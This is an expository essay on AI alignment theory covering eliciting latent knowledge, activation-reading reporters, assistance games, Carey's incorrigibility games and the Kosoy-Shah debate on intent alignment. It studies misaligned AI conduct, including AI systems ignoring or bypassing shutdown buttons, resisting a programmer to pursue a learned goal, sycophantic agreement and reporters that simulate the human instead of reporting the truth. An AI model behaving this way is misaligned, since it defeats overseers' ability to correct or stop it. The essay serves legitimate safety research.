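A critic of the 2021 report used logic to argue that even a guaranteed translator might not help. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns something to each word. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in a standard formal language is true under at least one interpretation. Training a reporter on H's answers amounts to searching for an interpretation that uses the predictor's variables and makes those answers true. A great many such interpretations may exist, and some could assign the predictor's variable for eggs to the word "diamond".

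More labels would eliminate most accidental matches of this kind, since eggs and diamonds don't come and go together for long. It is harder to eliminate the interpretation that "the diamond is in the vault" means the footage would convince H that it is. Under that interpretation, every one of H's labels is true, including the 50 that H got wrong because of glare. A reporter that faithfully applies this mistaken interpretation gives the same answers as a human simulator.

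So the reporter must be rewarded for answers that are true under the intended interpretation, not just under some interpretation, and logicians have little to offer on how to identify the intended one. The critic proposed training the reporter on the work of experts who study how neural networks work inside, so that it learns from the predictor's structure as well as from H's answers. The experts could also follow each concept from its first appearance in training, as historians trace how a planet got its name. The critic admitted that the reporter would copy any systematic errors the experts made. At worst it would simulate the experts, which is an improvement only if they are harder to fool than H.

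### Will training find the right translation by default?

Some researchers expect the simple method to work. Christiano and colleagues report that people who are optimistic about alignment tend to assume either that training on easy questions will produce honest answers to hard ones, or that weaker AI systems will help solve the problem before it becomes serious. In an online discussion, one sceptic compared the worry to the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that no learning method is best for every possible problem but which engineers mostly ignore. Another participant replied that engineers can ignore the theorems because they have seen learning methods generalise well in many real cases, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about translation.

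There is some reason for optimism, because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and a strong model trained on a weaker model's faulty labels often ends up more accurate than its teacher. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that this happens when the student already has the intended concept, which makes the truth simpler to fit than the teacher's mistakes. But they expect some systematic errors to survive. If people reward flattery, for example, agreeing with the user is a simple rule that fits many of the labels.

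*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for finding what a model judges to be true, using either easy labelled examples or no labels. In one test, the statements differed in political leaning as well as in truth, and most methods picked out the leaning even though the prompt clearly asked about truth. Another test mixed mathematical problems with political opinions that have no factual answer, and many methods were at least as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. A good reporter should indicate that such a question is open, as A should with carbon-14. No method did well on all three of the paper's challenges. The models had 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current systems may do better, but the results are a reason not to rely on that.

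### Reading a model's internal state

Researchers can now build reporters for real language models. These reporters use a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary language. To check such a reporter, we have to know whether its answers come from the activations or from somewhere else.

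Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They first used a standard set of questions, such as which currency a country uses. A reporter based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained to read activations got 64% right on average. The same model also got 64% when given only the original text, so the questions couldn't show whether the reporter had read the activations.

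They then invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained a target model on their biographies. The reporters had never seen this material, so they could answer only by reading the target's activations. They scored zero on all six attributes, although the target had learned the facts. Li and colleagues also reversed the roles, pairing a reporter that had learned the facts with a target that hadn't. A faithful reporter should have scored zero, since the facts weren't in the target's activations. The scores ranged from 12% to 50%, depending on the method and the attribute.

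These reporters answered from their own knowledge, not from a model of what H would believe, so they aren't quite human simulators. But the failures are closely related, because in both cases a plausible answer comes from somewhere other than the internal state H asked about. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that a reporter can also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, much as the vault's simulator answers from the footage.

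Other results are more encouraging. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models could learn to describe their own internal features, including ones they had not seen in training, and that this depended on access to their own workings. But in the training runs in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), accurate self-reports lagged far behind good decisions and then emerged abruptly. A model may therefore be good at a task for some time before its explanations of its decisions are reliable.

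*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a method that uses no human labels during the main stage of training. One model turns an activation into a written description, and a second turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for recovering the original, and they recover 60–80% of the variation. H doesn't grade the descriptions, so the models have no errors of H's to copy. But the critic's worry about interpretation returns, because the two models could in principle end up using a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the objective forces the text to be readable or to match what the activation means. In practice the text stays readable, because they start the pair on ordinary summaries and penalise drift.

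The researchers tested the descriptions by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a couplet, the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the difference into a change in the activation, and applied it to the model. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, which is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using. The descriptions also contain false details, such as a king who isn't in the text, so the researchers look for recurring themes.

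In a different approach, Harris and colleagues had the model learn to predict an evaluator while also reading how gullible that evaluator is. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model one-digit sums with a user's proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, and each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, they described an evaluator who could not be swayed, which the model had never encountered. The model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. With the descriptions in random order, the figure was 47.6%. Only six of the nine training runs worked. In the other three, the model kept agreeing with the user.

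If this worked in the vault, H could keep the simulator and change the person it simulates. H would have to describe someone who knows where the diamond is, because even the most careful viewer of the footage would miss a theft behind a perfect screen. The model would also need the right concept of knowing where the diamond is, and H would have no labels from the hidden thefts to check it against.

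## The value learner whose assumptions exclude the truth

A value learner is an AI that infers what a person wants from their choices or statements, then acts on that inference. Christiano's definition seems to suit such an AI well, because its job is to find out what H wants and do it. But it can infer only goals in its hypothesis space, the set of possibilities its design lets it consider. If H's real goal is outside that set, the learner can observe H for years and grow more confident in a wrong answer.

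In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers give an AI a reward function, which scores its actions and their results, and the AI looks for behaviour that scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning, the AI instead observes someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a system that watched a skilled pilot fly a helicopter, worked out the unknown numbers in a model of the flight, and then flew the helicopter itself.

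In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the AI acts alongside a human instead of only observing them. Both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the AI has to learn it from what the human does. For example, a babysitting robot might take the children to the park every Saturday. One Saturday the park is on fire, and their mother barricades the door and screams at the robot not to go. A robot with a fixed instruction would try to get past her. A robot playing an assistance game treats her behaviour as evidence about what she wants, and stays at home.

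The same reasoning can give an AI a motive to let H switch it off. Suppose the AI thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to H and a 40% chance of being worth -10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for H, who will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, is worth 6 on average. So the AI waits, but only because it is unsure about the plan. If it were certain that the plan was good, it would expect to gain nothing by waiting.

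### Surer and surer of the wrong goal

Suppose A watches H buy either an apple or an orange each day. A's designers described each purchase only by the kind of fruit, and they let A consider only two goals, that H prefers apples or that H prefers oranges. A assumes that people pick the fruit they prefer 80% of the time. In fact H has no preference between them and always buys the cheaper one. Apples are cheaper seven days out of ten.

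By Bayes' rule, each apple multiplies the odds that H prefers apples by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each orange divides them by 4. After seven apples and three oranges, the odds have grown by a factor of 4⁴, or 256. The last column of the table shows a second learner, which can see prices and starts with a 1% probability that H buys the cheaper fruit, with a 5% rate of slips.

| Days watched | Apples | Oranges | A's odds that H prefers apples | Second learner's belief that H buys the cheaper fruit |
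|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 256 to 1 | 88% |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 65,536 to 1 | 99.96% |
| 30 | 21 | 9 | About 17 million to 1 | Over 99.99% |

Ten days are enough to turn a 1% suspicion into a fairly confident belief, but a probability that starts at zero stays at zero however many days pass.

A takes over the shopping, and when the price of apples triples, it keeps buying them and H objects. If A gives an objection the same weight as the purchase of an orange, each objection divides the odds by 4, and H has to object twelve times before A thinks the two goals are equally likely. After the thirteenth objection, A switches to oranges, and it will keep buying them even when they cost more than apples. A has taken every objection into account without getting closer to what H wants.

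The data suggest that A's assumptions are wrong. On those assumptions, someone who preferred apples should buy oranges on 20% of days, but H buys them on 30%. Over 200 days, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. A won't detect the mismatch by applying Bayes' rule, which only compares the hypotheses with one another. The designers would have to add a separate check on whether any of the hypotheses fits the data.

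The damage done by a wrong model of H varies. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* constructs small biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But it also shows that, under reasonable assumptions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so better models of people would reliably help. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (2025) deals with people who judge an AI by what they believe it did, and proves that a broader model can sometimes stand in for the true model of those beliefs. Roughly, this requires a linear translation from the learner's features to the person's that is compatible with the person's beliefs. The fruit learner's features don't meet this requirement, because no weighted sum of "apple" and "orange" will track a price that changes every day.

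### Carey's sign error

An AI that defers to H because it is in doubt may stop deferring if a programming error removes the doubt. Carey (2017) demonstrated this with a series of small games in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In the first, the AI can take a risky route or a safe one. H's reward depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. H knows θ and recommends a route, but the AI chooses which to take. The risky route is worth 2 − 52θ to H, and the safe route is always worth 1.

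In nine games out of ten, the AI has the correct formula. In the tenth, a programmer made a sign error, so the AI scores the risky route as 2 + 52θ.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky route, real value to H | 2 | −50 |
| Risky route, as the faulty AI scores it | 2 | 54 |
| Safe route, on either formula | 1 | 1 |

The faulty AI is unsure about θ, as it should be under the theory of assistance games, and it can learn θ from H's recommendation. But it scores the risky route higher than the safe one whatever θ is, so it ignores the recommendation. The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of games, and these games lower H's average payoff by 2.5. The other 95% add at most 1.45, so H's average payoff is at most −1.05.

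Carey then put a shutdown button on the risky route. The button makes no difference if the AI decides for itself whether to obey. The faulty AI expects to gain from continuing, so it carries on, and H still loses 50. If the programmers instead hard-code the AI to stop when told, H can recommend the safe route and order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one. H then gets 1 when the AI is working properly and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9.

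The hard-coded button stops working if the AI can bypass it. Carey tried two remedies. The first gives the AI a large reward for shutting down, but the AI then shuts down even when nothing is wrong, so H gains nothing from having it. The second gives the AI a reward for shutting down equal to what it would have expected to receive if it had carried on after the button was pressed. This works if avoiding the button reduces the AI's reward by a trivial amount, but it fails if avoiding the button increases the reward by a trivial amount, for instance because the AI can put the button's parts to another use.

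Earlier theorems had seemed more reassuring. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved that when an AI departs from a person's orders, the person does at least as well on average as if it had obeyed. Carey points out that the proof assumes the AI has the correct beliefs about θ, given its evidence. An AI with the wrong formula doesn't, and more evidence won't necessarily correct its beliefs.

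Another of Carey's examples is a mismatch of concepts. Milli and colleagues had suggested that an AI should obey H for a trial period, check how well its model predicts H's orders, and act on its own only if the predictions are accurate. This test might catch the fruit learner, but it fails if H distinguishes a better action from a worse one and the AI's world model treats the two as a single action. Whenever H orders the better one, the AI sees only an order for "the action", so it concludes that it predicts H perfectly and passes the trial. It then performs the worse one forever. If the better action was shutting down, the AI will never shut down, and it will still record perfect agreement with H.

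Carey recommended using a small, separate module, rather than the value learner, to detect shutdown commands and override everything else. Its code should be simple enough for engineers to verify, and the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have a more general objection to assistance games. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates it with an AI that has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When the AI starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The AI infers that blue paperclips are wrong but can't tell which of the other two theories is right, so switching off may look like its best choice.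 But it could also resist, find out people's favourite colour, and make whatever it then believes they want. After that it would have no doubt left, and so no reason to defer. None of its three theories was true, so it would have used what it learned to pursue a wrong goal.

Stuart Russell, whose centre at Berkeley developed assistance games, disagreed. He held that the AI would let people switch it off, and that the argument has to start from a weak prior (the AI's initial beliefs) that narrows only gradually. He also considered a method for learning values to be real progress over a list of them, just as an algorithm for square roots is progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky granted the progress but denied that it helps with shutdown, because an AI that learns the wrong goal by a clever method still prefers to pursue that goal. A weak prior answers this objection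 well only if it gives some probability to what people actually want. Carey doubted that designers could guarantee this, since reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable and any real system will use shortcuts.

### Is the learner still trying to do what H wants?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning and alignment, put a case like this to Shah in a discussion under Christiano's post. In Kosoy's case, an inverse reinforcement learner makes inadequate assumptions about human behaviour and infers an entirely wrong reward function. Kosoy asked whether the learner is still intent-aligned, because it is trying to do what the user wants and is merely wrong about what that is. Kosoy also asked where being wrong about the user ends and optimising something unrelated begins. Dai had asked a similar question about the algorithm that overlooks mindcrime.

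Shah said the answer depended on the details, but that the learner Kosoy described was not intent-aligned. He acknowledged "the fuzziness here", but thought it especially clear that the learner was not corrigible.

This answer is surprising because Shah had recommended treating a well-meaning AI's mistakes as a matter of competence. Shah didn't explain it in detail, but the fruit learner suggests a reason. If H tells a human assistant "I just buy whatever's cheap", that corrects the assistant's false belief about H's tastes. If H tells A the same thing, A can only treat it as evidence for apples or for oranges, however often H repeats it. It is hard to argue that A is trying to do what H wants when nothing H could say would make A aim at it. Yet A does respond somewhat to H's wishes, since it will switch from apples to oranges if H's choices point that way. The trading program that only raises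 the value of a portfolio doesn't respond to its owner's wishes at all. A seems to be somewhere between that program and an honest assistant, and Christiano's definition has no category for this.

Shah's verdict on corrigibility is easier to defend, because Carey's faulty AI ignores an order to shut down and the fruit learner treats H's objections as mistakes by someone who really likes apples.

Kosoy concluded that whether an algorithm is intent-aligned depends on how we interpret it as well as on the algorithm itself. In Carey's game, for example, the faulty program has a plus sign in a formula where there should be a minus. As with Arbital's diamond maker, we can call this a false belief or a strange goal. The AI behaves the same way under both descriptions, but it is aligned only under the first. Shah agreed that interpretation plays a part, though he added that the interpreter needn't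 be human. He still thought an interpretation could provide a lot of evidence about whether a system was safe, and that most cases would be fairly clear to anyone who had all the information.

### Alpha's well-meant catastrophe

In Kosoy's other, stranger example, an AI called Alpha sincerely wants to help its user. Elsewhere, a malicious superintelligence called Beta can run simulations of Alpha's situation, and Alpha comes to believe that it is inside one of them. In the simulated world, a certain irreversible action would be good for the user. But Alpha is really in our world, where the same action reshapes everything according to Beta's values. Kosoy calls this an acausal attack because Beta influences Alpha through Alpha's own reasoning about what Beta might be doing, without having to send anything into our world.

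To see how good intentions could lead to this, suppose the action gains the user 10 if Alpha is in the simulation and loses the user 1,000 if it isn't. If Alpha is 99.9% sure it is in the simulation, it calculates an expected gain of about 9 and goes ahead.

Alpha can't tell by observation whether it is in Beta's simulation, because the simulation would have to match everything Alpha sees or be ruled out at once. Alpha's conclusion therefore depends on the probability it assigned to each possibility at the start. Arbital's diamond maker also concluded that it was living in a simulation, but only because its hypothesis space didn't include a universe with nuclei. Alpha's hypothesis space does include the truth, but Alpha gives it too little weight.

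In a later discussion, Kosoy illustrated why a careful reasoner might favour the simulation by asking readers to imagine that it explained precise details of our physics, such as the values of certain constants, that nothing else could. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* examines a related worry about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. The method doesn't account for the possibility that it is running on a computer inside the universe it is predicting. The post treats this as a mistake that lends the worry some credence, but expresses many reservations about whether the attack would work.

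Shah agreed that a well-intentioned AI could in theory make a catastrophic mistake like Alpha's, but said it would be quite surprising, especially if its designers had trained it to be corrigible. He argued that if Alpha could predict that its user would forbid the action, it wouldn't be corrigible, and it would be hard to call it intent-aligned. Kosoy answered that Alpha might predict wrongly, because the user in Beta's simulation would say yes. She added that the real user might also say yes after being manipulated. She also thought that if Shah had to appeal to corrigibility, he was conceding that intent alignment wasn't enough.

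He saw no argument that the scenario was likely, or more likely than the ordinary failure in which an AI pursues something other than what people want. The first very capable AIs might not think about simulations, and it might be impossible to construct a hypothesis that would convince them. Kosoy replied that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if the loss would be enormous and the solution may take long to find.

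Shah explained his priorities with a puzzle. You have to say whether 21 coin flips you can't see produced more heads than tails. You can easily build a machine that misreports each flip 1% of the time, or you can try to build a perfect one, with a 50% chance of finishing it in time. The rough machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time, while trying for the perfect one gives it 75% of the time, if you guess whenever you fail to finish. Shah offered this only to show that an easy, imperfect method can be the better plan, not as a model of alignment. The puzzle still shows where the two disagreed, because Kosoy could accept the arithmetic and still doubt that the failures left by intent alignment are as small and harmless as a misread coin.

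### A "true reward" with nothing attached

Shah also argued that the right prior would protect an intent-aligned AI from Beta. Kosoy accepted this, but said that the protection would then come entirely from the prior. An AI could have beliefs about both the world and a "true reward", which by definition scores outcomes as the user truly would. If the AI maximises the expected true reward, it is trying to do what the user wants, and anything terrible it does is an innocent mistake. But Kosoy said that such an agent "can be anything at all" unless its prior contains specific assumptions that connect the true reward to the user.

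For example, the prior might assign probability 1 to the true reward being the number of paperclips, whatever the user says or does. This AI will turn everything into paperclips while trying to do what it believes its user wants. By Kosoy's argument, relabelling one variable could make even Christiano's stereotype of a misaligned AI, which also wants paperclips, count as aligned.

The obvious repair, requiring that the user's words and actions can change the AI's belief about the true reward, is too weak. It would disqualify the paperclip maker, since nothing its user does changes its belief, but not the fruit learner or Carey's faulty AI, which adjusts its estimate of θ when H gives an order. To disqualify those two, we would have to say how accurately the AI's variable must follow what H wants, and over what range of situations. That means defining a good enough translation of H's wishes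 into the AI's terms, which Christiano's definition was supposed to let us treat as a separate question of competence.

Shah completely agreed, and asked whether the same wasn't true of Kosoy's own approach. Kosoy wants to specify how an AI will learn, write down assumptions about reality, and prove a subjective regret bound, which means that under those assumptions the AI will perform nearly as well as possible by the standard of its prior. In her version, the prior guarantees that some actions are safe in the short term, such as leaving the world alone and asking the user restricted questions. This excludes any hypothesis on which Alpha must act at once without consulting anyone, so Beta can't exploit one. Shah saw no reason why the designers of an intent-aligned AI couldn't exclude the same hypotheses.

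So a narrow hypothesis space ruins the fruit learner but protects Alpha. Designers must exclude the hypotheses an attacker could use and keep the true one, and neither researcher claimed to know a general way to tell them apart. Shah said that assistance games and regret bounds both "pass the buck" by requiring a well-specified hypothesis space. He added that intent alignment does the same by leaving someone else to define "trying".

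Kosoy argued for doing the mathematics anyway because a proof shows which assumptions would be enough. People can then use physics, cognitive science and experiments to judge whether those assumptions are realistic. Shah worried about the assumptions nobody thinks to question. An engineer might prove that a bridge will withstand wind and traffic, yet it could still collapse because the engineer had never heard of resonance, in which small pushes at the right rhythm build into large swings. Kosoy replied that resonance follows from the equations for even a simple oscillator. A proof that covers every force within certain limits therefore covers resonance, whether or not the engineer has thought of it. This is a good reply if the limits are realistic, but it would not have helped Carey's programmer, whose mistake was in the formula itself. Kosoy continued the argument in an essay, *The reasonable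 effectiveness of mathematics*, and later remarked that none of the key participants in the wider debate about theory seemed to have changed their views much.

In the exchange, Kosoy listed the components of a proposed design in which an AI learns by questioning its user, and asked which of them intent alignment requires. Shah, who was defending Christiano's definition, expected an intent-aligned AI to cope, at least in most situations, with a user who gives inconsistent answers or none, or whose beliefs and preferences change. He made an exception for one part of the translation problem, translating hypothetical situations from the user's frame into the AI's, which he said was important to have but perhaps not covered by intent alignment.

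### What behaviour can't show

In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that we can't avoid these problems by giving the learner every possible goal and every possible account of how people make mistakes, and letting it find the combination that fits. They divided a person's behaviour into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which describes how the person turns wants into actions, errors included. The learner sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and many different pairs of p and R produce the same behaviour.

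For H's shopping, three such pairs are:

- H plans perfectly, and wants to buy exactly what H does buy each day.
- H plans as badly as possible, and wants to avoid exactly those purchases.
- H wants nothing, and follows a fixed rule that happens to produce the same purchases.

All three fit every purchase H has made or will make. Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity doesn't help here. Absurd pairs like these are about as simple as any pair that fits, and the sensible account, in which H has ordinary wants and makes ordinary human errors, is probably more complicated. A learner therefore needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and it can't get these from watching them. Experiments on people who act on false beliefs supply assumptions of this kind.

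Their theorem is about inferring people's goals. Applying it to an AI's failures is an inference, though a natural one, since an AI's behaviour also depends on its aims and how well it plans. If A keeps buying apples, it may have a good aim and a false belief about H, or it may aim to buy apples and have no false belief. If the theorem applies to AIs, someone who has only a record of what an AI did could not tell whether it was incompetent or misaligned without assuming something about how it plans. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes nearly the same point about AI. It argues that behavioural measures of whether a system has goals depend on what the researcher already assumes about goals and agents, and that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

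We usually have more evidence than behaviour, though. One commenter objected that inverse reinforcement learning ignores what we know about the kind of agent we are observing, such as that people evolved by natural selection. We know even more about an AI, because engineers can read its code or probe its internal states. But *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* points out that such probes depend on what the internal states mean, and the example of the vault's reporter shows how hard that is to establish.

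Engineers can also change the AI. They could give A a record of prices and let it consider that H might be buying the cheaper fruit. They could then see, as the doctor did with Burge's patient, whether A gives up its mistake once it can understand the mistake.

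## People who act on mistaken beliefs: experiments in inferring what they want

Suppose A watches H leave home, walk to a café that closed last week, and walk back. If A assumes that H knew about the closure, it will conclude that H wanted a walk. In fact H wanted coffee and didn't know the café had closed. A misreads H because their world models differ, but here the faulty model is H's, and A's mistake is to assume that H shares its beliefs.

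Some invented numbers show how A could do better. Suppose H is equally likely to want coffee or a walk. Someone who wants coffee goes to the café 90% of the time if they think it is open and 2% of the time if they know it has closed. Someone who wants a walk happens to go that way 20% of the time. If A is certain that H knew the café had closed, the odds are 10 to 1 that H wanted a walk. If A instead allows a 50% chance that H hadn't heard, the odds are 2.3 to 1 that H wanted coffee. A also becomes 83% sure that H thought the café was open, so it learns about both H's belief and what H wanted from the same trip.

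Like the fruit learner, an A that ignores H's beliefs becomes more confident in the wrong goal as it sees more evidence. If H makes the same mistake with a closed café in each of three towns, this A's odds that H wants to walk rather than get coffee rise to 1,000 to 1. An A that allows each time for the chance that H didn't know the café was closed reaches odds of 12 to 1 in favour of coffee.

Inferring beliefs and wants together is an established method in cognitive science. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work by Chris Baker and colleagues, who modelled people as planners acting on beliefs that may be false. In one of Baker's examples, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people who see this conclude that he was hoping for a third truck,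 which wasn't there. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) describes a method that also infers facts the observer can't see. If A didn't know whether the café was open, H's walk would be some evidence that it was. To keep the calculation manageable, the method considers only a finite list of beliefs the person might hold.

### Players who misjudge gravity

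Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied people who know what they want but are wrong about how a machine moves. The researchers assume that a person chooses sensibly according to an internal model, T, of what each action will do. The probability of choosing action a in situation s is proportional to e^Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) is the value the person expects from the action. Reddy and colleagues calculate Q from T, whereas ordinary inverse reinforcement learning calculates it from the real physics.

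The method has two stages. The first finds the T that makes the person's actions most likely in tasks whose goals are known. The second uses the same T to infer what the person is trying to do in new tasks. The first stage needs tasks with more than one goal, because if every task has the same target, the person's actions also fit someone who believes that any button leads straight to it.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on simulated users in a grid of 49 squares, any of which could be the target. The users had the buttons mixed up, so "left" might move them down. A standard learner that assumed they knew the buttons inferred the wrong rewards, but it inferred accurate ones once it had the users' internal model, meaning their beliefs about what each button did. Another program tried to learn the rewards and the internal model at the same time, without known goals. It did better than chance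 but much worse than the two-stage method, which first learned the internal model from tasks with known goals. The researchers connect this result to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they plan.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 45 rounds with help from the program and 45 without, in an order that varied between players. The program chose T from 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters. The setting that best explained the players' actions was a slower game with weaker forces, which fits the researchers' impression that players underestimated gravity.

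The program worked out where a player expected each button press to take the craft, then fired whichever thruster would bring it closest to there in the real game. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less (p < 0.0001 for both). Without it, they gave an average of 6.42 out of 7 to "I understood how to complete the task", but only 2.75 to "My intended actions were carried out". The second rating rose to 5.25 with help, even though the program was replacing some of their commands. A program that followed every button press exactly would have done less of what these players wanted.

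The experiment can't confirm that the program found the players' real beliefs, because nobody can observe those directly. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes. The program inferred only the player's next intended movement, and the test of learning a person's rewards used simulated users.

### The bakery behind an unlocked door

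People also plan with simplified models that leave things out, which cognitive scientists call construals. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who overlooks this gap in her model concludes that she prefers fast food.

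Their formal version replaces the question "which rewards R explain the path ζ?" with a question about rewards and construal together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

Here T̃ is the person's simplified account of what actions do. A standard learner sets T̃ equal to the true account, T, and infers only R.

Rane and colleagues also give an upper bound on how much worse a learner can do on the real task by ignoring construals. The bound is γdM/(1 − γ)², where M is the size of the largest reward, γ is the weight on later rewards, and d is the largest gap between T and T̃ for any one action. If γ is 0.9 and M is 1, the bound is 90d, while the values of any two ways of behaving can differ by at most 20. The bound therefore allows the worst possible result once d reaches about 0.22, which happens if Alice is wrong by just 11 percentage points about what one action does in one place. Most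 mistakes of that size will presumably do far less harm than the bound allows.

To see whether the damage occurs in practice, the researchers simulated people walking through three mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow one. Some of the blocks in their way had gaps that a person might not notice. In the hardest case, the person preferred pink and didn't notice the gaps. She reached pink in the first maze, where she didn't need a gap, and settled for yellow in the other two.

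The table gives an illustrative calculation in which people choose their preferred goal 90% of the time if they think they can reach both.

| What the person is like | Pink in maze 1 | Yellow in maze 2 | Yellow in maze 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, notices gaps | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Prefers yellow, notices gaps | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Prefers pink, misses gaps | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
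| Prefers yellow, misses gaps | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

A learner that considers only the first two rows favours yellow by 9 to 1. Three more mazes with the same results would make it 81 to 1. A learner that considers all four rows, and starts with equal probability on each, favours pink by about 5 to 1. This is because of the first maze; the second alone would make yellow somewhat more likely. To favour pink, the learner therefore needs both the extra rows and a situation in which the person's ignorance makes no difference. Reddy and colleagues' tasks with known goals serve a similar purpose.

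In the researchers' simulation, the standard learner inferred the wrong preference with high confidence in the hardest case, while the learner that modelled construals inferred the right one. The two did about equally well when the person noticed the gaps. A hundred human participants then watched the same walks and judged whether each person had noticed the gaps and whether they preferred pink. In the hardest case, 70% identified the preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Participants' answers correlated at 0.970 with those of the learner that modelled construals and at 0.757 with those of the standard learner.

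Those correlations compare only four cases, so they are weak evidence about how people reason. The instructions also told participants that some walkers might miss the gaps, and that a walker would always choose the preferred goal if it seemed reachable. So participants didn't have to think of the missing rows themselves, and 30% still got the hardest case wrong.

### Can extra wants make up for missing beliefs?

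*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a learner with a rich enough list of possible wants could do without modelling the person's beliefs. The experiment used a simulated driver who tends to overlook ice. On an icy patch, the car slips sideways 40% of the time and may hit a parked car. The driver goes onto the ice because they plan as if it weren't there, not because they want to be on it.

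The researchers gave a standard learner the driver's true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice between traffic cones. It could also adjust its estimates of how randomly the driver acted and how much the driver cared about later rewards. After 100 drives, its best model of the driver still fit poorly. The real driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the inferred driver mostly crossed one and sometimes never arrived. Liking ice doesn't produce the same behaviour as failing to notice it, so a bad fit can sometimes reveal that a learner is missing a possibility.

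Banerjee and colleagues' own method assumes that the rewards are known and infers what the driver overlooks. They tested it on simulated drivers, 1,000 in the small grid world and 215 in traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. In the traffic scenes, it recovered each driver's habits of attention fairly reliably from about 12 minutes of driving. In the grid world, it was less accurate about a tendency to ignore parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that even a driver with this tendency usually pays attention. They haven't yet tested the method on human drivers, and they leave learning rewards and attention together to future work.

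### Leaving out what seems obvious

Mistaken beliefs also affect what people ask for. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a person who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The person wants good tea but doesn't say so, and the robot uses the stale leaves nearest to it. Asking "is that all you need?" wouldn't have helped much, because people leave out whatever they can't imagine happening differently. Nobody thinks to specify that tea should contain water, but a person can easily answer "would you mind if the tea was not made with water?"

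The robot therefore needs to know which details to ask about. Suppose the person also suggests a plan: fetch the ladder, climb up to the good leaves, and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, which the person doesn't know. But it can work out what would be true at the end of the plan if the person's beliefs were correct, and the unstated wants must be somewhere in that list. It gives each fact f on the list a weight:

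e^(−β × |C(H's plan) − C(best plan for the stated goal plus f)|)

C counts steps, and β measures how efficiently the person plans. The researchers set β to 1 in their tests. Suppose the suggested plan has seven steps, all of which are needed to make good tea, but any tea can be made in three. Then "the leaves are good" gets a weight of 1, while a fact that any three-step plan would bring about gets e⁻⁴, or about 0.02, because the extra steps make sense only if they achieve something the person wants. "The robot used the ladder" also gets a high weight, so the robot has to ask whether the ladder matters.

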